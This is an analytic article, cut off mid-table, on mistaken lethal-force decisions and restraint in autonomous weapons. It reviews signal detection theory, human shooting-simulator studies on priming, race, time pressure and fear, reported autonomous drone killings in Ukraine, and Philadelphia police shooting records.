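# Building restraint under uncertainty into autonomous systems near lethal force

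## The two errors in using lethal force, and the machines involved

In a mistake-of-fact shooting, the shooter falsely believes that the person they shoot is armed or about to attack. Police officers, soldiers and guards all make this mistake. Engineers now build machines that perform some of the steps between filming a person and firing a weapon, and these machines can make the same mistake or lead a human into it.

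In a typical case, an officer answering a call about a possible trespasser finds a man who fits the description. The man quickly pulls something from his pocket, and the officer has a fraction of a second to decide whether it is a phone or a gun and respond. Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, staged this scene on a big screen for more than 300 serving officers armed with laser guns. The object was a phone, but 28% of the officers who had heard only the basic dispatch call shot the man, according to the university's account, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020).

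Those officers made a false alarm by treating a harmless person or object as a threat. A miss is treating a real threat as harmless or failing to detect it, as when an officer mistakes a gun for a phone. Either error can kill someone. Both are mistakes of fact, which differ from bad judgement about a scene the officer has read correctly. *A Reasonable Officer* describes an experiment that shows the difference. Of 122 participants, 25 made a mistake of fact and shot a bystander who had quickly pointed a phone at them to film. Fourteen shot a person who held a knife but was threatening only self-harm, an error of judgement that better eyesight would not have prevented.

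### Sensitivity and the firing threshold

Radar engineers and psychologists had worked out a theory of such decisions, called signal detection theory, by the mid-1950s, and most of the vocabulary comes from it. As Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025), the observer places each case on a single scale of evidence. Guns tend to score higher than phones, but a phone pulled out quickly in bad light can look more like a gun than a real gun half hidden by a sleeve. Because the scores overlap, no rule gets every case right. The observer has to pick a level, which psychologists call the criterion, and respond "gun" above it. Where the response is a shot, the criterion is the firing threshold, the strength of evidence or the probability of a threat above which a person or machine uses force. Each decision has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the object is a gun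 and whether the observer responds "gun".

| | Officer shoots | Officer holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| Gun in the hand | Hit | Miss |
| Phone in the hand | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Sensitivity is how well a person or machine tells threats from harmless cases, regardless of where the threshold is set. The usual measure, d′, is the distance between the average scores of real threats and harmless cases, in units of their spread (the standard deviation). Researchers calculate it from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

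Suppose an officer has a d′ of 2 and sets the threshold halfway between the two averages. This officer shoots 84% of the people holding guns and 16% of the people holding phones. If the officer demands more evidence by raising the threshold half a standard deviation, false alarms drop from 16% to 7%, but misses rise from 16% to 31%. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other. Lowering both requires better evidence, through a clearer view, more time or keener perception. At a d′ of 3, with the threshold halfway, both error rates are 7%.

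A fall in wrongful shootings could therefore mean that officers have become better at telling who is a threat, or only that they have become more reluctant to shoot. Distinguishing the two requires also counting the times they failed to shoot someone who was a threat.

Thresholds also shift for reasons unrelated to the scene. In the experiment reported in *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot*, sleep-deprived people became more inclined to shoot, but their sensitivity to armed targets did not change significantly. According to *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, observers can also adjust their threshold to the benefits and harms of each outcome, which is the kind of shift a designer would want.

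Worse evidence can also lower the threshold for shooting. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) put 79 American soldiers in a virtual world where figures in friendly or enemy camouflage walked towards them. Some figures wore a clear pattern and others a blend of the two. Blending raised false alarms, in which soldiers shot friendly figures, from about 12% to about 28%. The soldiers became worse at telling friend from enemy, but they also became more willing to shoot. In the sessions where an error brought a vibration instead of an electric shock, they shot 64% of the enemies in clear uniforms and 81% of those in blended ones, because they were shooting more figures overall. A miss and a false alarm carried the same penalty, so the penalties gave soldiers no reason to favour firing when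 in doubt. Each soldier made only fifteen such decisions per session, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Telling people to wait until they are sure can put them in danger. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* recounts an experiment in which suspects held a gun pointed at the ground, then raised it and fired, which took 360 milliseconds on average. Officers who already had their weapons aimed needed 380 milliseconds to fire back, so an officer who waits for the gun to move will, on average, fire after the suspect does. A robot has no life to lose, but if it waits too long, the people it is there to protect can still be harmed.

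### Base rates, calibration and restraint

The base rate is the share of real threats among all the people or objects examined, and it affects how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose a gun detector catches 90% of guns and gives a false alarm for 1% of unarmed people. If 10,000 people walk past and ten carry guns, the detector raises nine correct alarms and about a hundred false ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. If a thousand carry guns, ten alarms in eleven are real, even with the same detector and threshold.

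People adjust at least partly to base rates. *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* reports an experiment in which participants set a stricter threshold when targets were rare than when they were frequent. Wrong expectations can lead to errors. Priming is the effect of earlier information, such as a radio report, on how someone reads a later scene. When Taylor's officers were falsely told that the man "appeared to be holding a gun", the share who shot him when he had only a phone more than doubled. It was reasonable for them to take the report into account, since a true report of a gun does make a gun more likely.

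A machine that reports probabilities needs to be calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match outcomes. Of the cases it rates as 90% likely to be threats, about 90% should turn out to be threats. Calibration differs from sensitivity. Software that gave every person in the first crowd a 0.1% chance of carrying a gun would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it could not tell any of them apart. Near a weapon, it is more dangerous to have a system that usually ranks armed people above unarmed ones but is badly calibrated. Such a system may state 99% where 60% is right, and anyone who sets a firing threshold by those numbers will shoot far more harmless people than they expect.

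Calibrated restraint means withholding force in proportion to the uncertainty and to the harm a mistake would do, while still acting on real threats. The last condition matters because a system that can never fire has a false-alarm rate of zero but stops no threats. A machine can hold back in several ways. Abstention means refusing to answer or act because the evidence is too weak. Deferral passes the decision to a human or to a slower process. A safe state is the condition a machine falls back to when something fails or is unclear, such as weapon locked and position held. Less-lethal force, such as pepper spray or a stun device, is meant to stop a person without killing but can still injure or kill.

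### How close the machine stands to the trigger

This section sorts military robots into four degrees, by how much of the decision the machine has already made by the time someone fires. For understanding wrongful shootings, this is more useful than the usual sorting by whether the human is in the loop, on the loop or out of it, which the reference entry *Warfare* (2026) uses.

Detectors that only alert armed humans are the furthest from the trigger. Some schools, for example, run software on their security cameras to spot guns. Its alerts can send officers to a scene primed to expect a gun.

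With remotely piloted robots and drones, the machine carries the weapon, and a human looks, judges and fires. The best-known police case is from Dallas, where Micah Johnson, an Army reservist, shot and killed five police officers on 7 July 2016. After hours of negotiation broke down into gunfire, the police killed him with a robot carrying an explosive. It was the first time American police had used a robot to kill, according to experts in The Texas Tribune's *Police Use of Robot to Kill Dallas Suspect Unprecedented, Experts Say* (2016). The robot was an ordinary model for inspecting suspected bombs, and the charge was a pound of C4, according to KFYO's *Grand jury clears Dallas police in 2016 sniper shooting*. The police chief, David Brown, said he asked how much explosive his officers were using, told them not to bring the building down, and gave no other guidance, according to DW's *Dallas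 police defend use of robot-bomb*. Two students were hiding in the same building during the standoff. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*.

Humans made every judgment in Dallas, and the police did not mistake a harmless man for a gunman. But the case raises a question that applies to every armed police robot, which is whether officers who can safely wait must wait. A robot keeps officers out of the line of fire, which ought to give them more time, though Brown said the police saw no other option. In late 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots with explosives where lives were at stake and no alternative remained, as Har and Lauer reported in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (2022). The supervisors reversed the decision the following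 week.

Armed robots are no longer rare in Ukraine. Livingstone's *'We don't have infantry'* (2026) reported that machines increasingly hold the front line, and Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) described an assault that Russian drones defeated. "Zero soldiers" means that no soldiers accompanied the robots on the ground, but a human operator may still have controlled each gun.

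Systems that recommend targets, such as the US military's Maven software, are a step closer to lethal force. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), AI in American military practice may help to detect, identify or rank targets while a human makes the final decision. The human is then choosing from candidates that software has helped to select. The article also mentions AI-assisted targeting in Ukraine and in the Iran war.

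The last degree is the autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This is close to the US Defense Department's definition, which Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat as standard in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They point out that the definition is broad enough to cover missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar, and even landmines. The line between autonomous and supervised weapons is also unclear. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its area. A commander can switch it off, but a human cannot watch and react nearly as fast as the gun. Many drones in Ukraine are also close to this line, because an operator picks the target and machine vision then steers the last part of the flight.

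### The reported killings in Ukraine

Two reports from Ukraine describe drones that went past that border and killed people. They rest on very different evidence.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, said that in 2024 his drones flew to the front in a "Terminator mode", with no video feed or other link, and killed Russian soldiers. New Scientist broke the story on 10 June 2026 with him as its source. The Oxford Internet Institute's notice of the article, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), describes the source as a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his company ran the trial once and has not repeated it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) gives at least two dead. Small Wars Journal reports that the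 test used ten drones near Chasiv Yar and that Kyiv has not confirmed it, so the public case depends on Kokhanovskyy's word.

"Everything it sees will be killed", he told New Scientist. If his description is right, the weapon did not distinguish between people, and the choice of area was almost the only restraint. Anyone who uses such a weapon assumes that everyone in the area is a legitimate target, a base rate of 100%.

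The second report, in The New York Times on 24 August 2026, concerns a Russian drone attack on a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July that killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. They found cameras but no antennas, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. They also found a small Nvidia computer containing unencrypted terrain images and code that, the experts said, showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise. Reporters photographed such computers in two other drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. All of this comes from one side in the war, but it is physical evidence and much stronger than Kokhanovskyy's account. Experts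 believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

According to the investigators, operators chose the gas station and the drone was meant to identify a propane tank there by itself. The Insider reported that it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. Nothing suggests that the software mistook a person for a tank, so this was not a false alarm as the table defines it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Even a detector that recognises propane tanks perfectly does not detect who is standing beside them. Restraint in such a weapon would have to cover the people around the target and what the drone does when it cannot reach the target.

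### Policing and war

Who counts as a real threat depends on whether the shooter is policing or fighting a war. Police may generally shoot someone only because of what that person is doing, which in most countries means posing an imminent danger to life. In the United States the test is whether the officer acted reasonably, and an officer can pass it despite being wrong about whether the person had a gun. *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (Blair, Pollock and colleagues, 2011) examined this standard. The policing rules also apply to private guards, who usually have narrower powers.

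Under the law of war, whether a person may be attacked depends first on whether they are a combatant or a civilian. A soldier may therefore shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep or walking away. The law protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and it also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

A sensor would therefore have to detect different things in the two settings. Taylor's officers had to judge an action, a hand leaving a pocket, while the soldiers in the study by Cantelon and colleagues had to identify a uniform. Software that recognised enemy uniforms without error would resolve much of a soldier's uncertainty about whether to shoot, though not whether the wearer was trying to surrender. Recognising guns without error would resolve much less of a police officer's uncertainty, because many people carry guns lawfully and threaten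 nobody. The base rates also differ, since nearly everyone in an enemy trench is a lawful target and almost nobody on a city street is. A machine that used the same threshold for firing on the street as in the trench would be wrong nearly every time it fired on the street.

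## Why people shoot at harmless objects in simulator experiments

Researchers have run many thousands of trials in which people decide whether to shoot someone who may be holding a phone or a gun. Some experiments use still pictures and buttons, and others use life-size films and modified pistols. Researchers have varied what the shooter hears beforehand, the race and posture of the person on the screen, the time allowed, and the shooter's fear and tiredness. Each of these factors can change the evidence the shooter takes in, the threshold for firing, or the time available, and the remedy depends on which of the three has changed. For example, a sharper camera does not correct a threshold that a radio report has lowered.

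### Prior information

Taylor's *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* is the clearest demonstration of priming in police work. The experiment tested 306 officers from 18 agencies in two states, who had served for 11 years on average, according to Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*. About a third heard only a basic call about a trespasser. The dispatcher also told the rest either that the man appeared to be holding a gun or that he appeared to be talking on a phone. In the film, the man then pulled an object from his jacket and pointed it at the officer.

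When the object was a phone, 28% of officers who got no update from the dispatcher shot the man, compared with 62% of those who expected a gun and 6% of those who expected a phone. Half of the officers, chosen at random, saw a different film in which the man drew a handgun, and all of them shot him regardless of what the dispatcher had said. Officers who expected a phone seemed to fire much later than the others, though Taylor offered this as an informal observation.

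These results do not show whether the reports changed the officers' threshold for firing or what they perceived. Telling the two apart requires both hit rates and false-alarm rates, but Taylor's hit rates were 100% in all three groups, so they could not show any difference between the groups.

If the officers' d′ was 3.5 regardless of what they had heard, changes in their threshold for shooting could alone produce all three false-alarm rates, and they would still shoot at least 97% of the gunmen. If a false report of a gun instead cut d′ to 2.2, because officers who expected a gun took in less of the object itself, they would still shoot over 99% of the gunmen. With roughly fifty officers watching each version, they could easily have shot every gunman in either case.

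The officers' later accounts do little to decide between the two explanations. Inlander's *Study: Cops with erroneous dispatch information more likely to shoot in error* reports that they often explained their decision by the way the man had pulled the object out of his pocket, and that none of them mentioned the dispatcher. Taylor concludes that the dispatch report shaped how they saw the movement. That may be right, but people often misjudge what influenced them, and an officer whose threshold for shooting had dropped might give the same explanation.

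Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, ran a less realistic experiment that avoids the perfect scores. They showed 102 students and 51 police officers pictures of men holding either a handgun or something harmless, such as a wallet or a soda can. Participants had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before half of the pictures, they read that the man was armed, which was true three times in four. With that warning, they shot 20% of the unarmed men, compared with 15% without it, and failed to shoot 16% of the armed men, compared with 22%. The formula for d′ gives about 1.8 in both conditions, so by that measure the warning shifted the threshold but did not change sensitivity.

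Johnson and colleagues read the same data differently, because they also analysed how long people took. They used the drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of evidence. The tally begins somewhere between a "shoot" boundary and a "don't shoot" boundary. Noisy scraps of evidence push it one way or the other, and the person responds when it reaches a boundary. Fitting the model to choices and response times yields four quantities:

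- the starting point, which is the person's leaning before any evidence arrives
- the drift rate, which is the average strength and direction of the evidence
- the distance between the boundaries, which is how much evidence the person collects before responding either way
- the time spent on everything else, such as moving a finger

The warning changed the drift rate, so evidence built up faster towards "shoot" when the man had a gun and more slowly towards "don't shoot" when he did not. It did not make people start closer to the "shoot" boundary, as a trigger-happy person would, and if anything it moved their starting point slightly away from shooting. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a warning turns an open search into a search for confirmation.

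However, a changed drift rate does not prove that people saw the object differently. In a second experiment, Johnson and colleagues changed only the points that 102 other students could win. When the points favoured shooting, false alarms rose from 21% to 39% and misses fell from 40% to 19%. The starting point moved towards "shoot", as expected, but the drift rates changed as well. Points would not obviously change how a wallet looks. It is more plausible that people who have a reason to shoot count weaker signs as signs of a gun, and that this appears in the model as a change in evidence. "Evidence" in these studies therefore includes how a person interprets the scene as well as what reaches the eye.

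Reports also tend to lose their uncertainty before they reach the officer. In November 2014 an officer in the United States shot and killed Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old playing with an airsoft pistol, within seconds of arriving. The person who called the police had said that the pistol was "probably fake" and that he was "probably a juvenile". The dispatcher passed on neither remark, according to a passage quoted in *Use-Of-Force Decision-Making Processes* (Frayne and Clawson, 2023). Software that sends officers a gun alert without the probability that the object is a gun omits the same kind of information.

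### Race in button-press tasks

Psychologists have studied race more than any other influence on these decisions, mostly with two computer tasks. In one, the weapon identification task that Keith Payne introduced in 2001, a Black or White face appears for a fifth of a second, followed by a gun or a hand tool, and the participant identifies the object. People recognise guns more readily after a Black face than after a White one. When Payne made them hurry, they also mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face.

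Joshua Correll and his colleagues followed in 2002 with the first-person shooter task, which Johnson and colleagues later adapted. Participants see a series of street scenes, then a Black or White man holding a gun or a harmless object, and press "shoot" or "don't shoot". *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) gives the usual scoring. Participants earn 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lose 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. To score the most points, they should therefore shoot whenever the chance of a gun exceeds one in three. Many false alarms result from following this rule, so only differences between conditions mean much, and the overall error rates are weak evidence about the police.

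With 630 milliseconds to respond, the typical participant shoots more unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. With 850 milliseconds, this difference in errors tends to disappear, and participants instead differ in speed. They are quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. Police officers usually show only the difference in speed. Correll's group analysed the errors with signal detection theory and concluded that people set a lower threshold for shooting Black targets.

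Pleskac and colleagues reached another conclusion by applying the drift diffusion model to four experiments with a total of 318 White students. Race did not move the starting point closer to "shoot" in any experiment, so the students were not more inclined to shoot Black men before looking at the object. Race instead changed the drift rate, which is how strongly the evidence they gathered favored shooting or not shooting. In the fourth experiment, with 108 participants and a deadline of 630 milliseconds, they shot 31% of the unarmed Black men and 28% of the unarmed White men. They failed to shoot 22% of the armed Black men and 24% of the armed White men. The students also tended to collect slightly more evidence before responding to a Black man, perhaps to keep their own prejudice in check.

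Laboratory evidence that race causes people to shoot unarmed targets is weaker than commonly believed. Pleskac and colleagues pooled the four experiments and found a clear effect of race only for armed men, with evidence for shooting building up faster when the man was Black. The estimated effect for unarmed men was in the same direction, but its margin of error included zero. In *Pulling away from the trigger*, a large experiment with a similar task, participants were more likely to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, but race made no difference for unarmed men. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* reports a similar effect for Arab targets. About 440 police officers and civilians responded faster and made fewer errors when an armed man was Arab than when he was White.

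The racial difference in errors also depends on what people know in advance. When Johnson and colleagues told participants the man's race at least two seconds before he appeared, neither students nor officers showed the difference. Officers on patrol often have such a description. The standard task, in which participants first learn the man's race when they see him and the object, may therefore exaggerate the effect of race on dispatched calls, though it may be a better guide to chance encounters.

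### Race in life-size simulators

James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, found the opposite. They tested 80 patrol officers from Spokane, Washington, 76 of them White, in simulators of the type police use for training. The officers wore uniforms, stood three metres from the screen and carried real Glock pistols modified to fire infrared light. They talked to actors in filmed scenes such as domestic disputes and traffic stops. At the end of each scene, the suspect either pulled out a gun and began to fire or produced something harmless. In one harmless scene, a polite, nervous driver reached quickly into the glove compartment and thrust a black wallet out of the window.

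The officers shot the unarmed suspect in 54 of 387 scenes with a White suspect (14%) and in 2 of 274 with a Black suspect (under 1%). They also took about 200 milliseconds longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White suspects. Yet in a separate test of how quickly people pair faces with objects, 96% of the officers associated Black faces with weapons, and their scores did not predict whom they shot. The article gives the difference in wrongful shootings as slightly more than threefold, but its counts show that the odds were about 22 times higher for White suspects. The natural logarithm of 22 is 3.1, so the article probably reports a regression coefficient as a ratio.

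The two methods could disagree for several reasons. A participant at a keyboard has to press a button even to spare someone, whereas an officer with a pistol spares someone by doing nothing. James and colleagues argue that doing nothing comes more naturally to people who are unsure. In the button task, the object alone determines the correct answer. Frayne and Clawson object that police do not shoot people simply for having a gun. In a filmed scene, the suspect's behaviour matters too. The Spokane officers also had more time, taking over a second on average to shoot an armed suspect, which is long enough to check a first impression. James and colleagues favour another explanation, that officers have learned to fear the social and legal consequences of shooting a Black person.

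The films may also have caused some of the difference. In the button task, experimenters photograph the same man with a gun and with a harmless object, and participants see dozens of these pictures. Each Spokane officer saw at most seven scenes with an unarmed White suspect and five with an unarmed Black one. James and colleagues matched these scenes closely for language, distance and speed of movement, but different actors played them. One or two unusually startling gestures by White actors could account for many of the 54 errors.

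A newer, larger experiment makes it hard to believe that realism alone reverses the effect. Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues tested 659 Milwaukee police officers for *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*. The officers used realistic handguns to respond to filmed encounters, including day and night traffic stops in which the driver either complied or did not. They mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed White ones, but only when the suspect was not antagonistic. As in the button tasks, the difference in the model came from the evidence and not from the starting point. The Milwaukee study deserves more weight than the Spokane one because it tested eight times as many officers and deliberately varied the suspect's behaviour. The results also suggest looking for racial differences in encounters without open hostility, where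 a stereotype may have more influence on the decision.

### Time pressure and fear

Shorter deadlines harm accuracy far more than most other changes to the task. In experiments by Pleskac and colleagues, students given 750 milliseconds to respond shot about 11% of the unarmed men and failed to shoot about 12% of the armed ones. Students given 630 milliseconds shot about 30% of the unarmed men and failed to shoot about 23% of the armed ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told armed men from unarmed ones, was 2.4 with the longer deadline and 1.3 with the shorter one. The two groups were different students who saw slightly different pictures, so the deadline may not explain the whole gap. But both error rates were higher with the shorter deadline, whereas a change only in willingness to shoot would have raised one and lowered the other. According to the model, hurried people settled for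 less evidence, and the evidence they gathered was weaker.

Lowering the gun can give an officer more time to decide whether to shoot. In a later simulator experiment with 313 officers, Taylor found that holding the gun at navel height instead of pointing it at the man in the scenario cut mistaken shootings from 64% to 30%, according to KUNM's *Low held gun can reduce police officer error study shows*.

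Fear has a different effect. In 2012 Arne Nieuwenhuys, Geert Savelsbergh and Raôul Oudejans had 36 police officers decide whether to shoot suspects who appeared briefly and either fired a gun or surrendered. In the frightening condition, a small cannon could shoot plastic pellets back at the officers. With the cannon on, the officers shot more of the surrendering suspects, fired sooner at the armed ones and aimed less accurately. Their eye movements hardly changed, so the researchers inferred that the frightened officers were acting more on what they expected to see, which amounts to a lower threshold for shooting.

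Stronger stress may also impair perception. Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, studied 24 people on a military close-combat course who fought a fellow trainee with painful but non-lethal ammunition. On average, the exercise lasted 28 minutes and each participant was hit by 69 rounds. Their salivary levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose about sixfold. Immediately afterwards, they estimated that the exercise had lasted about 15 minutes and that they had been hit about 26 times. Those whose cortisol rose most tended to underestimate most. Trainees who had been more likely to fire on an unarmed role player in a separate, earlier assessment also lost track of more during the fight. The study was small and correlational, so it cannot establish that stress caused the wrongful shots, and the same people may simply be worse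 both at keeping track of events and at deciding when to fire.

### The shooter's own state

Holding a gun seems to make people more likely to report seeing one. In five experiments that Jessica Witt and James Brockmole published in 2012, participants judged whether a person in a picture was holding a gun, and they responded by moving either a gun or a ball. Those with the gun answered "gun" more often. Biggs and colleagues cite this as evidence that what people are able to do affects what they perceive, though participants holding a gun could equally have needed less evidence to answer "gun". Either way, the guns that armed patrols always carry may bias their judgement of whether someone else is armed.

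Working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds, may protect against such influences. Heather Kleider and her colleagues reported in 2010 that officers with less working memory made more shooting errors if a distressing film had upset them. Tiredness seems to act more like fear, since the sleep-loss experiment found a lowered threshold for shooting. Johnson and colleagues list fatigue among the conditions that change racial differences in the shooter task.

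In *Cardiac afferent activity modulates the expression of racial stereotypes*, 30 people did the shooter task with pictures timed to appear either as the heart contracted or between beats. The racial pattern in their errors differed between the two timings. The statistical support was modest (p = 0.027), and a three-way interaction in a sample of 30 often fails to replicate.

Stable traits of officers appear to matter less than these passing states. *The MMRMA Deadly Force Project* (Aveni, 2008) found that an officer's age, assignment, experience and gender had little bearing on apparent readiness to shoot in ambiguous scenes. Police experience does help people judge what they see. In the first experiment by Johnson and colleagues, officers made errors on 15% of the pictures and students on 21%, mainly because the officers were better at telling guns from other objects.

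### Posture, visible weapons and unclear objects

People rely heavily on how a person stands and what is in their hands. Biggs, Pettijohn and Gardony (2021), in *When the response does not match the threat*, asked participants to rate how threatening figures looked and, in separate tasks, to decide whether to shoot. Posture and the presence of a weapon both changed the ratings. The ratings predicted the decisions extremely well across all the figures, but poorly for ambiguous ones. Participants seemed to use additional rules of their own when they were unsure.

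A threat score that a machine gives a person can agree almost perfectly with human decisions over a large set of cases, because most are easy, and still be a poor guide in the few where someone might wrongly shoot. An engineer who wants to know how people use such a score has to examine the ambiguous cases separately.

Where people look also affects how well they can tell a weapon from a harmless object. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, links accurate decisions about whether to shoot with quick and precise attention to the right place. In one of those studies, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18% to 71% as the encounter developed.

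Making targets harder to identify can either raise or lower the rate of false alarms. When Pleskac and colleagues blurred the objects in the shooter task, misses rose from 9% to 13%, but false alarms fell slightly, from 12% to 10%. Blended camouflage raised false alarms among the soldiers in the virtual-reality experiment. The results probably differ because blurring removes the features that make a phone resemble a gun, whereas a blended uniform gives a friend some of the enemy's features. A designer therefore cannot assume that bad images will make people, or software, more likely to hold fire.

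Surroundings have had a less consistent effect. Correll's group had reported that racial bias disappeared when the men appeared in dangerous-looking neighbourhoods. Pleskac and colleagues varied the neighbourhood in three experiments and got a different effect each time. Clothing may matter too, and *What Influences Shooter Bias?* (2017) examines it together with neighbourhood and race.

The table lists the main effects. The percentages come from tasks of very different difficulty, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

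| Cause | Effect | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| False report of a gun | False alarms 28% → 62% (*Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*) | Threshold or evidence; perfect hit rates hide which |
| True report of a phone | False alarms 28% → 6% (same experiment) | Threshold or evidence |
| Warning of a weapon, right 75% of the time | False alarms 15% → 20%, misses 22% → 16% (Johnson and colleagues) | Threshold by signal detection; evidence by the diffusion model |
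| Points that favour shooting | False alarms 21% → 39%, misses 40% → 19% (Johnson and colleagues) | Mainly threshold |
| Black instead of White man, button task | False alarms 28% → 31%, misses 24% → 22% (Pleskac and colleagues) | Evidence |
| Black instead of White suspect, Spokane simulator | False alarms 14% → 1% (James and colleagues) | Unknown |
| Black instead of White suspect, Milwaukee simulator | More false alarms, only for non-antagonistic suspects (Pleskac and colleagues) | Evidence |
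| Deadline of 630 instead of 750 milliseconds | False alarms 11% → 30%, misses 12% → 23%, in different groups (Pleskac and colleagues) | Time, and through it evidence |
| Gun held at navel height instead of aimed | False alarms 64% → 30% (KUNM) | Probably time |
| Fear of being hit | More shots at surrendering suspects (Nieuwenhuys and colleagues) | Threshold |
| Sleep loss | Greater readiness to shoot | Threshold |
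| Blurred object | False alarms 12% → 10%, misses 9% → 13% (Pleskac and colleagues) | Evidence |
| Posture and visible weapon | Large changes in threat ratings, which predict ambiguous decisions poorly (Biggs and colleagues) | Evidence |

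## What records of real shootings and military strikes show

Experimenters can calculate an error rate in a simulator because they know how many harmless people appeared on the screen. Police records mostly cover encounters that ended in gunfire or serious injury, so they can show how many of the people police shot were unarmed, but not how often police shoot the unarmed people they meet.

### Mistaken shootings in Philadelphia

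Much of the research on mistake-of-fact shootings draws on George Fachner and Steven Carter's 2015 review of Philadelphia police shootings for the US Justice Department's COPS Office. The police database held more than 600 firearm discharges from 2007 to 2013, including accidents and shots at animals. Fachner and Carter kept the 364 incidents that involved another person, whether or not the bullets hit anyone. Of the 382 suspects in those incidents, 213 had a firearm and 59 (15%) had no weapon. Most of the others had a knife, a vehicle or another weapon. When a suspect escaped or nobody recovered the gun, the reviewers coded the weapon as unknown.

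They then sorted the 59 unarmed suspects by what had led to the shooting. Twenty-nine were shot because of a "threat perception failure", their term for a mistake of fact. The officer thought the suspect was armed because of a harmless object, such as a cell phone, or a harmless movement, such as tugging at the waistband. Another 20 shootings arose from physical struggles, in which officers often reported that the suspect had tried to take their gun. Six suspects had toy guns, three were unarmed accomplices of armed suspects, and one was shot by accident.

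Threat perception failures therefore accounted for about 8% of all suspects. The 15% figure, which some later writers give for mistake-of-fact shootings, covers everyone who was unarmed. But 8% is probably too low for these shootings, because an officer who mistakes a toy for a real gun has also made a mistake of fact. Adding the toy guns raises the share to 9%. Another twelve suspects had BB guns and counted as armed. If officers mistook all of those for firearms, the share would be 12%.

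Los Angeles police have their own category, "perception only" shootings, which made up 30 of the department's 211 shooting incidents (14%) from 2013 to 2017, according to *"Engineering Resilience" Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions*. The Associated Press (2023) reported that officers there opened fire 31 times in 2022, and that in five of those cases (16%) they believed the person had a gun but nobody found one. Both shares are higher than Philadelphia's, but the definitions differ too much for the comparison to show that Los Angeles officers make more mistakes.

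Fachner and Carter's tables combine misread objects and misread movements, so they do not show how many of the 29 cases belonged to each. The difference matters for sensor design. In 1999 four New York officers killed Amadou Diallo as he reached for his wallet, because they thought he was reaching for a gun. Software that recognised wallets perfectly could not have identified his until he took it out. In 2018 two Sacramento officers killed Stephon Clark, who was holding a phone, and better object recognition might have helped. But one of the officers also described Clark coming towards them with his hands out, so this case does not fit neatly into either category.

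The coding also depends on what officers later remembered. Philadelphia's internal investigators waited for the district attorney to decline charges before interviewing the officers who had fired. Most of those interviews took place at least three months after the shooting, when an officer would usually have known what the object was. Investigators recorded the interviews only in typed notes.

The table gives results by race for suspects whose race and armed status were both known. It leaves out five Asian suspects. An officer shot at one of them because of a threat perception failure.

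| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suspects | 285 | 34 | 32 |
| Unarmed | 45 (16%) | 5 (15%) | 8 (25%) |
| Threat perception failure | 25 (9%) | 2 (6%) | 1 (3%) |
| Physical struggle | 13 (5%) | 1 (3%) | 6 (19%) |

Officers misperceived a threat more often when the suspect was Black, but the difference was not statistically significant. One more mistaken shooting of a White suspect would have doubled the rate for White suspects. White officers also did not appear especially prone to misread Black suspects. In shootings of Black suspects, the rate of threat perception failures was 7% for White officers, 11% for Black officers and 17% for Hispanic officers, and these differences were not significant either.

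James and colleagues cite the Philadelphia review as evidence of bias against Black people, because misperception explained a larger share of the shootings of unarmed Black suspects than of other unarmed suspects. Someone arguing the opposite could cite the same table, which shows that White suspects were more often unarmed.

### The denominator problem

Any claim about bias depends on comparing a count of shootings with something else, and the choice of comparison can determine the conclusion. Suppose the police in a city shoot 30 people from group A and 30 from group B over several years.

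| Compared with | Group A | Group B | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 30 of 300,000 (0.01%) | 30 of 600,000 (0.005%) | Against A |
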